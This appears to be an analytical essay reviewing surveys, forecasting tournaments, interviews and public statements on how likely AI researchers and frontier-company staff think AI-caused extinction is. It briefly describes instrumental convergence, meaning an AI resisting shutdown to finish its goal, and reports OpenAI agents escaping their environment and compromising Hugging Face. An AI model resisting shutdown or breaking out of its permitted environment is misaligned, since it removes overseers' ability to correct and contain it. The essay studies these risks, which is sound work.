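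The same 20% is the most that one kind of vague answer could add to the share below 5%. A commenter on Grace's post guessed that many people write 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". If everyone who answered from 5% up to 10% meant that, and really believed the chance was under 1%, the share below 5% would be 62%. The other 38% answered 10% or more, and only a framing effect that also changed these higher answers could bring them below 5%.

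Rounding also prevents a precise count at the 1% cut-off, because someone who answers 1% might mean 1.4% or one in a million. Asking everyone who answered 1% or less to restate their estimate as odds would distinguish these cases.

### How much depends on who answers

The tournament's participants had more practice with small probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, compared specialists in the various threats with "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists.

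The individual forecasts behind those medians vary widely. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, analysed all 163 forecasts of extinction from AI. Seven were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. He converted the rest into annual risks, which correspond to total risks by 2100 ranging from 1 in 100 billion to about 92%, with a median of 1%. The forecast at the 95th percentile was roughly 390,000 times the one at the 5th. Including the zeros, slightly more than half of the participants gave 1% or less.

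Participants in the existential risk tournament could give tiny fractions of a percent, and many did, yet the AI specialists' median was still close to the 5% median among published researchers. This slightly eases the concern that asking for percentages rather than odds changes the answers. But there were only 29 specialists, and they had agreed to spend months on a tournament about existential risk. The tournament question also covered only extinction, not permanent disempowerment, so its answers ought to be lower.

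Other groups give far higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and thinkers in that field, asked attendees how likely they thought human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

The following month Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, polled the audience before and after a public talk by Soares about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer of the 89 people who completed both polls rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

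| Group | Median | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | more than half below 1% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | 3% | at least half at 3% or less |
| Published researchers, 2023 (HLMI question) | 5% | 42% below 5% |
| Existential-safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | nobody below 5% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | 40–60% range | fewer than half below 40% |

The Harvard poll described the outcome in the same words as the 2023 survey's general question, so the difference between the poll's median of about 50% and the survey's 5% comes mostly from other factors. Kestin and Soares point out that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title. They also note that they told respondents to assume AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. The poll also came after more than two years of further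 rapid AI progress. Its results don't show how much each of these factors contributed. The safety leaders' estimates are easier to interpret, because people who consider a catastrophe nearly impossible rarely make a career of preventing it.

This kind of selection could work in the opposite direction among people who build AI, and it may already affect a sample of machine-learning authors to some extent. Frontier developers' answers could differ from the 2023 results by as much as the safety leaders' answers do, and choosing a different question would not correct for that.

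Newcomers' estimates seem to change more easily than those of experienced people, which are fairly stable. At the Harvard event, 60% of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved to a higher range after about an hour of talk and discussion, and none moved lower. Among ten self-described experts, two moved down and none moved up. In the tournament, specialists and superforecasters remained about as far apart after four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. Just under a quarter of respondents to the 2023 survey had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so their answers may reflect a first reaction more than a settled view.

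### The respondents' record as forecasters

In the fall of 2023, respondents expected AI to need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026).

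Alpöge worked on the proof with Claude, so it doesn't quite meet the survey's definition, which required a solution "without more input from humans". Still, a forecast of 2050 now looks much too late.

Other experts also underestimated the speed of progress on this subject. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened about a year after publication. One early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI specialists had given an 8.6% probability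 to this happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the average probability assigned to what actually happened was 24.6% for specialists and 9.7% for superforecasters.

Accuracy on three-year forecasts has not so far shown whose estimates of extinction are right. The group with lower estimates made worse forecasts of AI progress, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions the tournament has resolved, which include questions on climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

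Whether the errors matter depends on why a person's estimate was low. A researcher who gave a small chance of disaster within 100 years because powerful AI seemed a century away now has good reason to revise that estimate. A proof in mathematics gives much less reason to revise an estimate that was low because the researcher expected powerful AI to remain under human control.

The 42% figure mostly concerns people of the second kind. The HLMI question was conditional on such powerful AI being built, so doubting that it would be built was not a reason to give a low answer. Expecting it to arrive late was a reason only for someone who thought the extra time would make AI safer.

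## Why some researchers judge catastrophe unlikely, and what worries them instead

A researcher may put the probability of catastrophe at 1% because they have studied the arguments and rejected them, or because they rarely think about the subject. New evidence is likely to affect these two researchers differently. Several surveys have asked researchers what worries them and which arguments they accept, and the answers give some idea of why some estimates are low.

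### What researchers worry about most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online preprint repository since 2020. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people who worked in universities or research organisations.

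The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They then assigned up to three topics to each of 3,718 answers.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (whether AI does what people want) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

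The 3.4% depends partly on how the team sorted answers into topics. They put an answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under a separate heading, although AI Impacts counts permanent and severe disempowerment as an extinction-level outcome. Adding the answers about alignment and control, disempowerment, superintelligent or sentient AI, and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%, which is still about half the share who mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

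Karanam, who did most of the sorting for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that company researchers named existential risk about as often as university researchers did. Company researchers were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and almost none named environmental damage. A larger share of them also agreed that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But industry and government together made up only 23% of the sample, or fewer than 1,000 people, and presumably few of them worked on frontier AI.

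When the team asked about the overall balance, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. Someone can think the benefits are at least as great as the risks and still think the risks are large. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Luye Bao and others surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group those with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% had ambiguous views, 21% were positive about AI and just under 10% were sceptical of it. Bao's team asked about AI's effects on society in general, so the groups don't show how likely the scientists think extinction is. Still, the scientists who saw high risks and high benefits have roughly the outlook of a risk-tolerant builder, and they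 were about twice as common as those who were purely positive.

### Why these answers are compatible with a 5% median

Only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, yet the median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an extinction-level outcome a 5% chance. These results are compatible because the first measures salience (how readily a danger comes to mind, and how much it matters to someone now) and the second measures probability. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI eventually causes human extinction, but who sees fabricated news stories every day, could easily name misinformation as their main worry.

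If the two samples held similar views, many researchers must answer this way. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even on the most generous count, only 12% of the London respondents named anything of the kind. At least two thirds of those who gave a 10% or higher chance would therefore have named something else.

The same gap can appear within a single group of experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks. The risk of overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when the specialists chose their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when they rated the severity of the likely harm. Part of this difference may arise because all the specialists chose concerns, but each rated severity only for risks they knew well.

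A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation, but few people rank their worries by multiplying probabilities by deaths. A danger that seems distant or beyond their influence is easy to put aside. Some of the 2023 answers were also conditional on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) existing, which a respondent might doubt. Still, a person who writes 5% when asked, and otherwise never thinks about it, may not hold the belief very firmly.

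A concern that comes up only in answer to a survey question is unlikely to make someone refuse a job or stop a project. Some researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or 10% may therefore behave much like those who answered zero. This affects how many people would be willing to build a dangerous system.

### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treated researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future and gave them no opportunity to describe the risks in their own terms. They think surveys that ask for predictions "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. They also cite work in the sociology of technology that predicts the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed.

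Researchers' lack of special knowledge about the future, like the casual answers that Dietterich suspects, matters little for finding out what potential builders believe.

Probabilities can also reveal uncertainty and disagreement rather than hide them. Murphy and colleagues separated the two in their panel's forecasts about AI and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation. Saeri and colleagues had their specialists divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. The specialists' overall ratings were fairly close together, but they disagreed sharply about how much probability to give to catastrophe, even after seeing one another's answers and reasons over three rounds between September and November 2025. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so its figures are weak evidence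 about extinction. But the researchers had to ask for probabilities to see that people can agree about the typical outcome and disagree widely about the worst one.

The open question has the opposite weakness, because someone who considers extinction impossible and someone who gives it a 20% chance can both answer "cyberattacks". The variety of worries also shows that researchers differ, but not how uncertain each of them is. Asking the same people both questions would show how many with high estimates rarely think about the danger, and how many with low estimates have considered and rejected it.

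### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closer to explaining why some researchers judge catastrophe unlikely. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

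| Statement | Agreed | Academics, mean | Industry, mean | Safety researchers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
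| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The means and percentages that Field reports imply only about 14 respondents from industry and seven or eight safety researchers. Chance probably doesn't explain why the safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, differ so much from the others. The differences between industry and academia are too small to mean much with so few people.

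At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that people overstate catastrophic risks and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because the two shares add up to 120%. Researchers can therefore reject the more alarming claims and still take the risks seriously.

The answers formed two patterns, which Field calls the "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent" worldviews. People who expected future AI to be a tool without its own goals also tended to think that others exaggerate the danger and that an off switch would always work. Those who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned. These worldviews match the two populations of experts that Growiec and Prettner describe. But the same correlations would appear if researchers' views varied continuously between the two, as the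 2023 estimates suggest.

People who held the tool view also tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. Believing that AIs can be turned off may make people more willing to build AGI, or wanting to build it may make them more likely to believe this.

Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, and only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to pursue certain subgoals, such as preventing people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Respondents familiar with the term "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI that is more capable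 than its supervisors, were less likely to agree that people can always turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest).

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety concepts may explain scepticism better than real disagreement does, but the evidence is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about safety, and the few safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms from their work, could alone account for much of the correlation.

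Field's own experiment tested the idea more directly. Participants rated the statements again after reading one of four short texts, chosen at random. The texts included an explanation of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had caused it. The reading took less than five minutes, so longer study could still change people's minds, but there is little sign that sceptical researchers only need to hear the argument.

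### Reasons for a low estimate

Researchers mostly give three kinds of reasons: that advanced AI is far off, that it will stay under human control, and that the predicted catastrophe doesn't make sense.

**Some researchers think advanced AI is far off.** In Field's survey, 42% considered AGI too distant to worry about. Some thought that present methods would never produce it, and one wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" O'Donovan and colleagues summarise a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 79% of the respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality.

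In the London survey, people's main worries also varied with their expectations about AGI, which 51% agreed is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who agreed named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed, who were five times as likely to name hype. But those who considered AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so believing that powerful AI is coming doesn't by itself make people cautious.

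**AI will stay under control.** *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The guests were not a representative sample of researchers, but they explained their reasoning at length. One of the optimists' main arguments was that AI is designed rather than evolved, and so lacks the drives that would lead it to harm humanity. Animals evolved an urge to survive because those that had it left more descendants, but engineers have no need to build that urge into a machine.

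The standard reply is instrumental convergence, which requires no survival instinct. An AI that only wants to finish a task still has a reason to avoid being switched off before the task is done. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool can answer that this assumes, without showing, that the AI will want anything at all. The two sides therefore disagree about whether training can produce lasting goals that nobody intended, which researchers can investigate.

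Yann LeCun argues that people could control AI even if it had goals. He expects capabilities to grow gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside them. Personal AI assistants, for example, would block attempts at manipulation much as spam filters block unwanted email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too fast for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, interviewed separately, argued that people can learn from a failed defence against hackers but not from extinction. If he is right, a long record of stopping smaller threats gives little reassurance about this one.

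**Other researchers reject the scenario itself.** They don't get as far as estimating when AGI will arrive or whether people could control it. One of Field's respondents considered it a misconception that AGI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another complained that a text about the risk contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Tim van Erven similarly objected that the 2023 survey specified no mechanism for extinction.

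Some people who think catastrophe is unlikely worry instead about what humans will do with AI. A respondent in the London survey dismissed the "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" of films and was concerned about how people deploy much less capable systems. The team classified this answer as malicious use, so that category includes at least one respondent who explicitly rejected the extinction scenario, alongside others who may consider extinction quite possible.

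Differences in values seem to explain relatively little of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in pairs, and traced each conflict to the premises where it began. On average, 40% of these premises concerned causes and effects, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and only 11% values. Optimists and pessimists on the podcast mostly agreed that extinction would be terrible, but disagreed about how AI works and what it will do. Evidence could in principle change many low estimates, but each reason for a low estimate would require different evidence.

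### What the progress of 2025 and 2026 changes

Recent progress is most relevant to the belief that advanced AI is far off. Field's definition of AGI requires it to be better at research than the best human scientists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 suggests that AI is close to this standard in at least part of mathematics. AI has also improved at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of research decisions in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

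Murphy and colleagues noted in 2025 that the great majority of their expert panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from later results that this forecast was a substantial underestimate.

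Field's survey, the London survey and the survey of association members all took place before most of this progress. Probably fewer than 42% of researchers would now say that AGI is too distant to worry about. The doubts about scaling are harder to judge, because companies have not relied on scale alone. Live Science mentions reasoning models, which gave more accurate answers than their predecessors, as another kind of advance. AGI could therefore be near even if scaling alone is not enough to reach it.

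Researchers who come to expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner don't necessarily raise their estimate of the risk much. When respondents to AI Impacts' survey moved their forecast for HLMI much closer in 2023, their median estimate of the danger did not change.

The evidence on control is more mixed. Optimists can point out that AI has become far more capable while people continue to direct it and shut it down, which is what we would expect if LeCun's gradual picture is right. Pessimists can reply that their argument is about AI capable of resisting, so the good behaviour of weaker systems proves little. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. The incident is evidence that AI doesn't always do what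 its makers intend, but OpenAI was able to respond, so people may still be able to correct failures as they happen.

Greater capability alone does little to resolve the doubts of researchers who think the extinction scenario makes no sense, because how AI would cause extinction remains unexplained. Incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions are more relevant because they weaken the objection that there is no evidence at all, but many steps still separate a security breach from human extinction.

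### Support for slowing down

A newer survey suggests that unease has grown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% of the respondents to AI Impacts' question about the pace of progress preferred it to be slower. The comparison is only suggestive without the newer survey's sample size, question wording and any probabilities it collected. The 2023 question was about AI progress worldwide and did not offer stopping as an option. If the newer survey polled only a few dozen people already concerned about safety, it would be much weaker evidence than a survey of several thousand published authors.

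Even a reliable majority for slowing AI development would not show how many researchers think catastrophe is unlikely. People can want slower development because of jobs, misinformation or the power of large companies, all of which came up more often than existential risk in the London survey. A researcher who wants the whole field to slow down may also keep building as long as competitors do.

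## What employees of frontier AI companies believe

Nobody appears to have published a representative, anonymous survey asking the staff of frontier AI companies how likely they think a catastrophe is. The companies could easily run one, since they know their employees and their roles, but if any has, it has kept the results private. The available evidence comes mainly from interviews, an open letter and statements by a few individuals, and it does not show what share of employees put the probability below 1%, 5% or 10%.

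Two surveys come close to measuring what employees of frontier AI companies believe about catastrophic risk. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, developed one of them with Coventry University. It is an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it covers the concerns employees could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where employees can disclose them. The topics AIWI lists don't include the probability of catastrophe. Even if the survey included it, worried people would probably be overrepresented because any employee can choose to take part.

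Respondents to the other survey, from 2021, did give probabilities. According to *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 responded. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research institutes passed it on to colleagues who studied such issues. The median answers to its two questions were 20% and 30%. But the respondents had already chosen to work on AI's long-term effects, and none gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

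Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) reported that most people at the companies "remain bullish" about steering the technology without harm to society or large job losses. It also quoted an OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, who had written, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios gave no figures for how common either attitude was. Being bullish also doesn't imply a low estimate of catastrophic risk, since nearly half of the net optimists in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

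### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what company researchers think. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI that can do AI research. They were especially interested in a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI, which builds still better AI, until the process no longer needs people.

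The interviewers invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants, who had been asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the remaining five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

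Twenty of the 25 people interviewed identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would advance faster than anyone could understand or control it.

Most participants with experience at a frontier company probably shared this view. At least six of the 11 current and former company researchers must have shared it, even if all 14 of the other participants did. The number is probably higher, because Field and colleagues describe the participants with little concern as largely academics.

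A ranking can't be converted into a probability, however, and the interviewers didn't ask for a probability in any of their 14 questions. A researcher who thought the total risk from AI was 0.5% could still consider automated research the worst part of it. The participants had also agreed to spend an hour on this subject, and many had published on it, so they had probably thought about it more than most of their colleagues.

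In the interviews, frontier-company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. The academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work, and one praised company leaders for raising the dangers themselves. In universities, raising the subject could harm a person's reputation. One doctoral student said that people who did so risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

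*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that participants gave for the divide: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, people inside them have watched AI exceed expectations, and the companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate.

The divide doesn't imply that company researchers see more danger than academics. Field found that whether people expected AI to improve itself beyond human ability was separate from whether they expected the result to be good. A company researcher who expects an intelligence explosion could give a very low estimate of the risk because they also expect people to remain in charge of it, while an academic could give the same estimate because they think the explosion will never happen.

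Company researchers and academics probably have different reasons for giving low estimates of catastrophic risk. If company researchers already expect AI to become extremely capable, few of them can be giving low estimates because they think advanced AI is far off. Those with low estimates must mostly expect it to stay under control, or find the extinction scenario implausible. Further progress in capabilities is then unlikely to change their minds, though it might well change an academic's.

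Some people inside the companies are sceptical too. One frontier researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected change to be gradual. Another thought AI might reach a worrying threshold that turned out to be "not that big of a deal". A third said some people at the companies "are not believers in AGI or something" but still took part in the discussions. Across the whole sample, 16 participants expressed some scepticism about runaway growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

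### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, a much larger group of employees signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Field put the total at 1,224 in August.

The signers wrote that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed. They said the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they saw "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

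The statement gives no probability, does not mention extinction, and does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of the company's co-founders. The chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman) also signed. Chief scientists are responsible for making AI more capable, so concern about losing control of it extends beyond safety teams.

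### What share of employees signed

No public source seems to give the number of people who could have signed or a breakdown of signatures by company. Of the first 20 signers listed on the statement's website, eight are from Anthropic, four from Google, four from OpenAI or its foundation, three from Meta and one from Thinking Machines. These are mostly senior or well-known people, so their employers are weak evidence of where the other signers work.

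Estimates of the total workforce are no better. A commenter on a 2023 AI Impacts post thought the major American developers had only "a few thousand" machine-learning researchers between them. The companies have grown since, and the signers include executives in charge of strategy and public benefit as well as researchers, so the table below uses a range of hypothetical totals.

| People who could have signed | Share who signed | Highest possible share with estimates below 5% |
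|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 41% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 24% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 6% | 94% |

The lower rows are probably closer to the truth. The last column assumes that every signer would give an extinction-level outcome at least a 5% chance, and that nobody else would. Even this generous assumption about the signers rules out very little. The lowest possible share is zero in every row, because everyone who didn't sign could also have a high estimate.

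The signatures are therefore compatible with the survey of published researchers, in which 42% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. If 10,000 company employees answered the same way, 5,800 would put it at 5% or more, nearly five times the number who signed.

### Reading signatures and silence

A person could sign the statement with almost any estimate of the risk, because some people would call a 1% chance of losing control of AI a "real risk" and others would reserve the phrase for 20%. The request is also modest, so someone who thinks disaster very unlikely might still want governments to have a way of slowing AI down, much as people insure houses they don't expect to burn.

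The signers who added comments gave varied reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that survival depends on coordination. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at the AI company Inherent, wanted time to understand changes across society. Schulman hoped the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Gao presumably has a high estimate of catastrophic risk, but the other two comments are as consistent with a low estimate as with a high one.

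Signing was also fairly safe for many employees because, as Field notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the statement. OpenAI had recently disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and some people may have signed out of alarm at that incident rather than from a settled view of the long-term risk.

People who didn't sign probably have lower estimates on average, since worry is a reason to sign. But an employee might also not have signed because they never saw the statement, distrust the US government with such tools, consider the request too weak, or never sign public letters.

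Worried employees may also think that speaking up would hurt them and achieve little. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes video testimonials in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge under which researchers at several companies would walk out together once an agreed condition was met. The pledge is for people who would stop working if enough others did but see little point in leaving alone. Until they walk out, outsiders might be unable to tell them from colleagues who see no danger.

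### Individual estimates in September 2026

Several people inside or close to the companies gave more specific views in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) notes that researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time key people still at the company publicly agreed.

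One of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10% in one of the video testimonials and called the figure "ridiculously high". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

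*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time frame or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | human extinction | within ten years |
| Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported |
| Christiano | "meaningful risk" | irreversible loss of control | "very near term" |
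| Irving | about 50% | human extinction | none stated |
| Williams | 70% (reportedly) | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These estimates can't sensibly be averaged. Hubinger and Nanda gave minimums, so either might believe the chance is 12% or 60%. Hubinger's figure also covers only extinction within the next ten years. An estimate that included permanent disempowerment and had no time limit would have to be at least as high. Williams's figure applies only if governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down, so someone who expected them to act could have a much lower overall estimate.

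Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 30%. According to Axios, Christiano also expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it before alignment improves, and thinks most people could then die. That forecast is conditional, and people may or may not avoid building superintelligence that early.

Axios points out that, inside an AI company, a 10% estimate "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology". Hubinger and Nanda may have meant this. Even so, neither would count as an AI developer who thinks the risk is low, because someone that uncertain has not concluded that AI is safe.

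A more cynical explanation is that such warnings are marketing, since they make a company's product sound powerful. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post this way, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. The people in the video testimonials insisted that their concerns were sincere. Marketing is a poor explanation for Hubinger's warning, because Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which few companies would choose to tell investors.

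### Safety staff and capabilities staff

Hubinger, Nanda, Christiano and several of the others who spoke out built their careers in AI safety, so their estimates are poor evidence about the beliefs of capabilities staff, whose job is to make AI more powerful.

People often go into safety work because they already think the danger is serious, and their work then consists largely of looking for ways AI could go wrong. The few safety researchers in Field's 2025 survey were far more worried than the researchers in industry. Employees who speak in public are even less representative. The video testimonials came from a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, which had little reason to seek out employees who weren't worried.

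A company could have 100 safety researchers who all put the risk at 20% and 900 capabilities researchers who all put it at 1%. Every statement from its safety team would be alarming, but 90% of its researchers, including most of the people needed to build the next system, would put the risk below 5%.

Some capabilities staff are worried, though. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of what it knows, and claimed that senior colleagues expressed more fear in private than in the press. Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, signed the July statement and wrote a paper in September with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act.

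It is hard to find capabilities researchers at the leading companies who publicly call the risk small under their own names. LeCun, the best-known sceptic, runs his own company. This doesn't show that few such researchers exist, because an engineer who thinks the chance of extinction is 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and journalists would have little reason to report it. At OpenAI or Anthropic, saying so might also sound like criticism of the employer, since both companies have endorsed a warning about losing control. The frontier researchers who expressed doubts to Field and colleagues did so anonymously.

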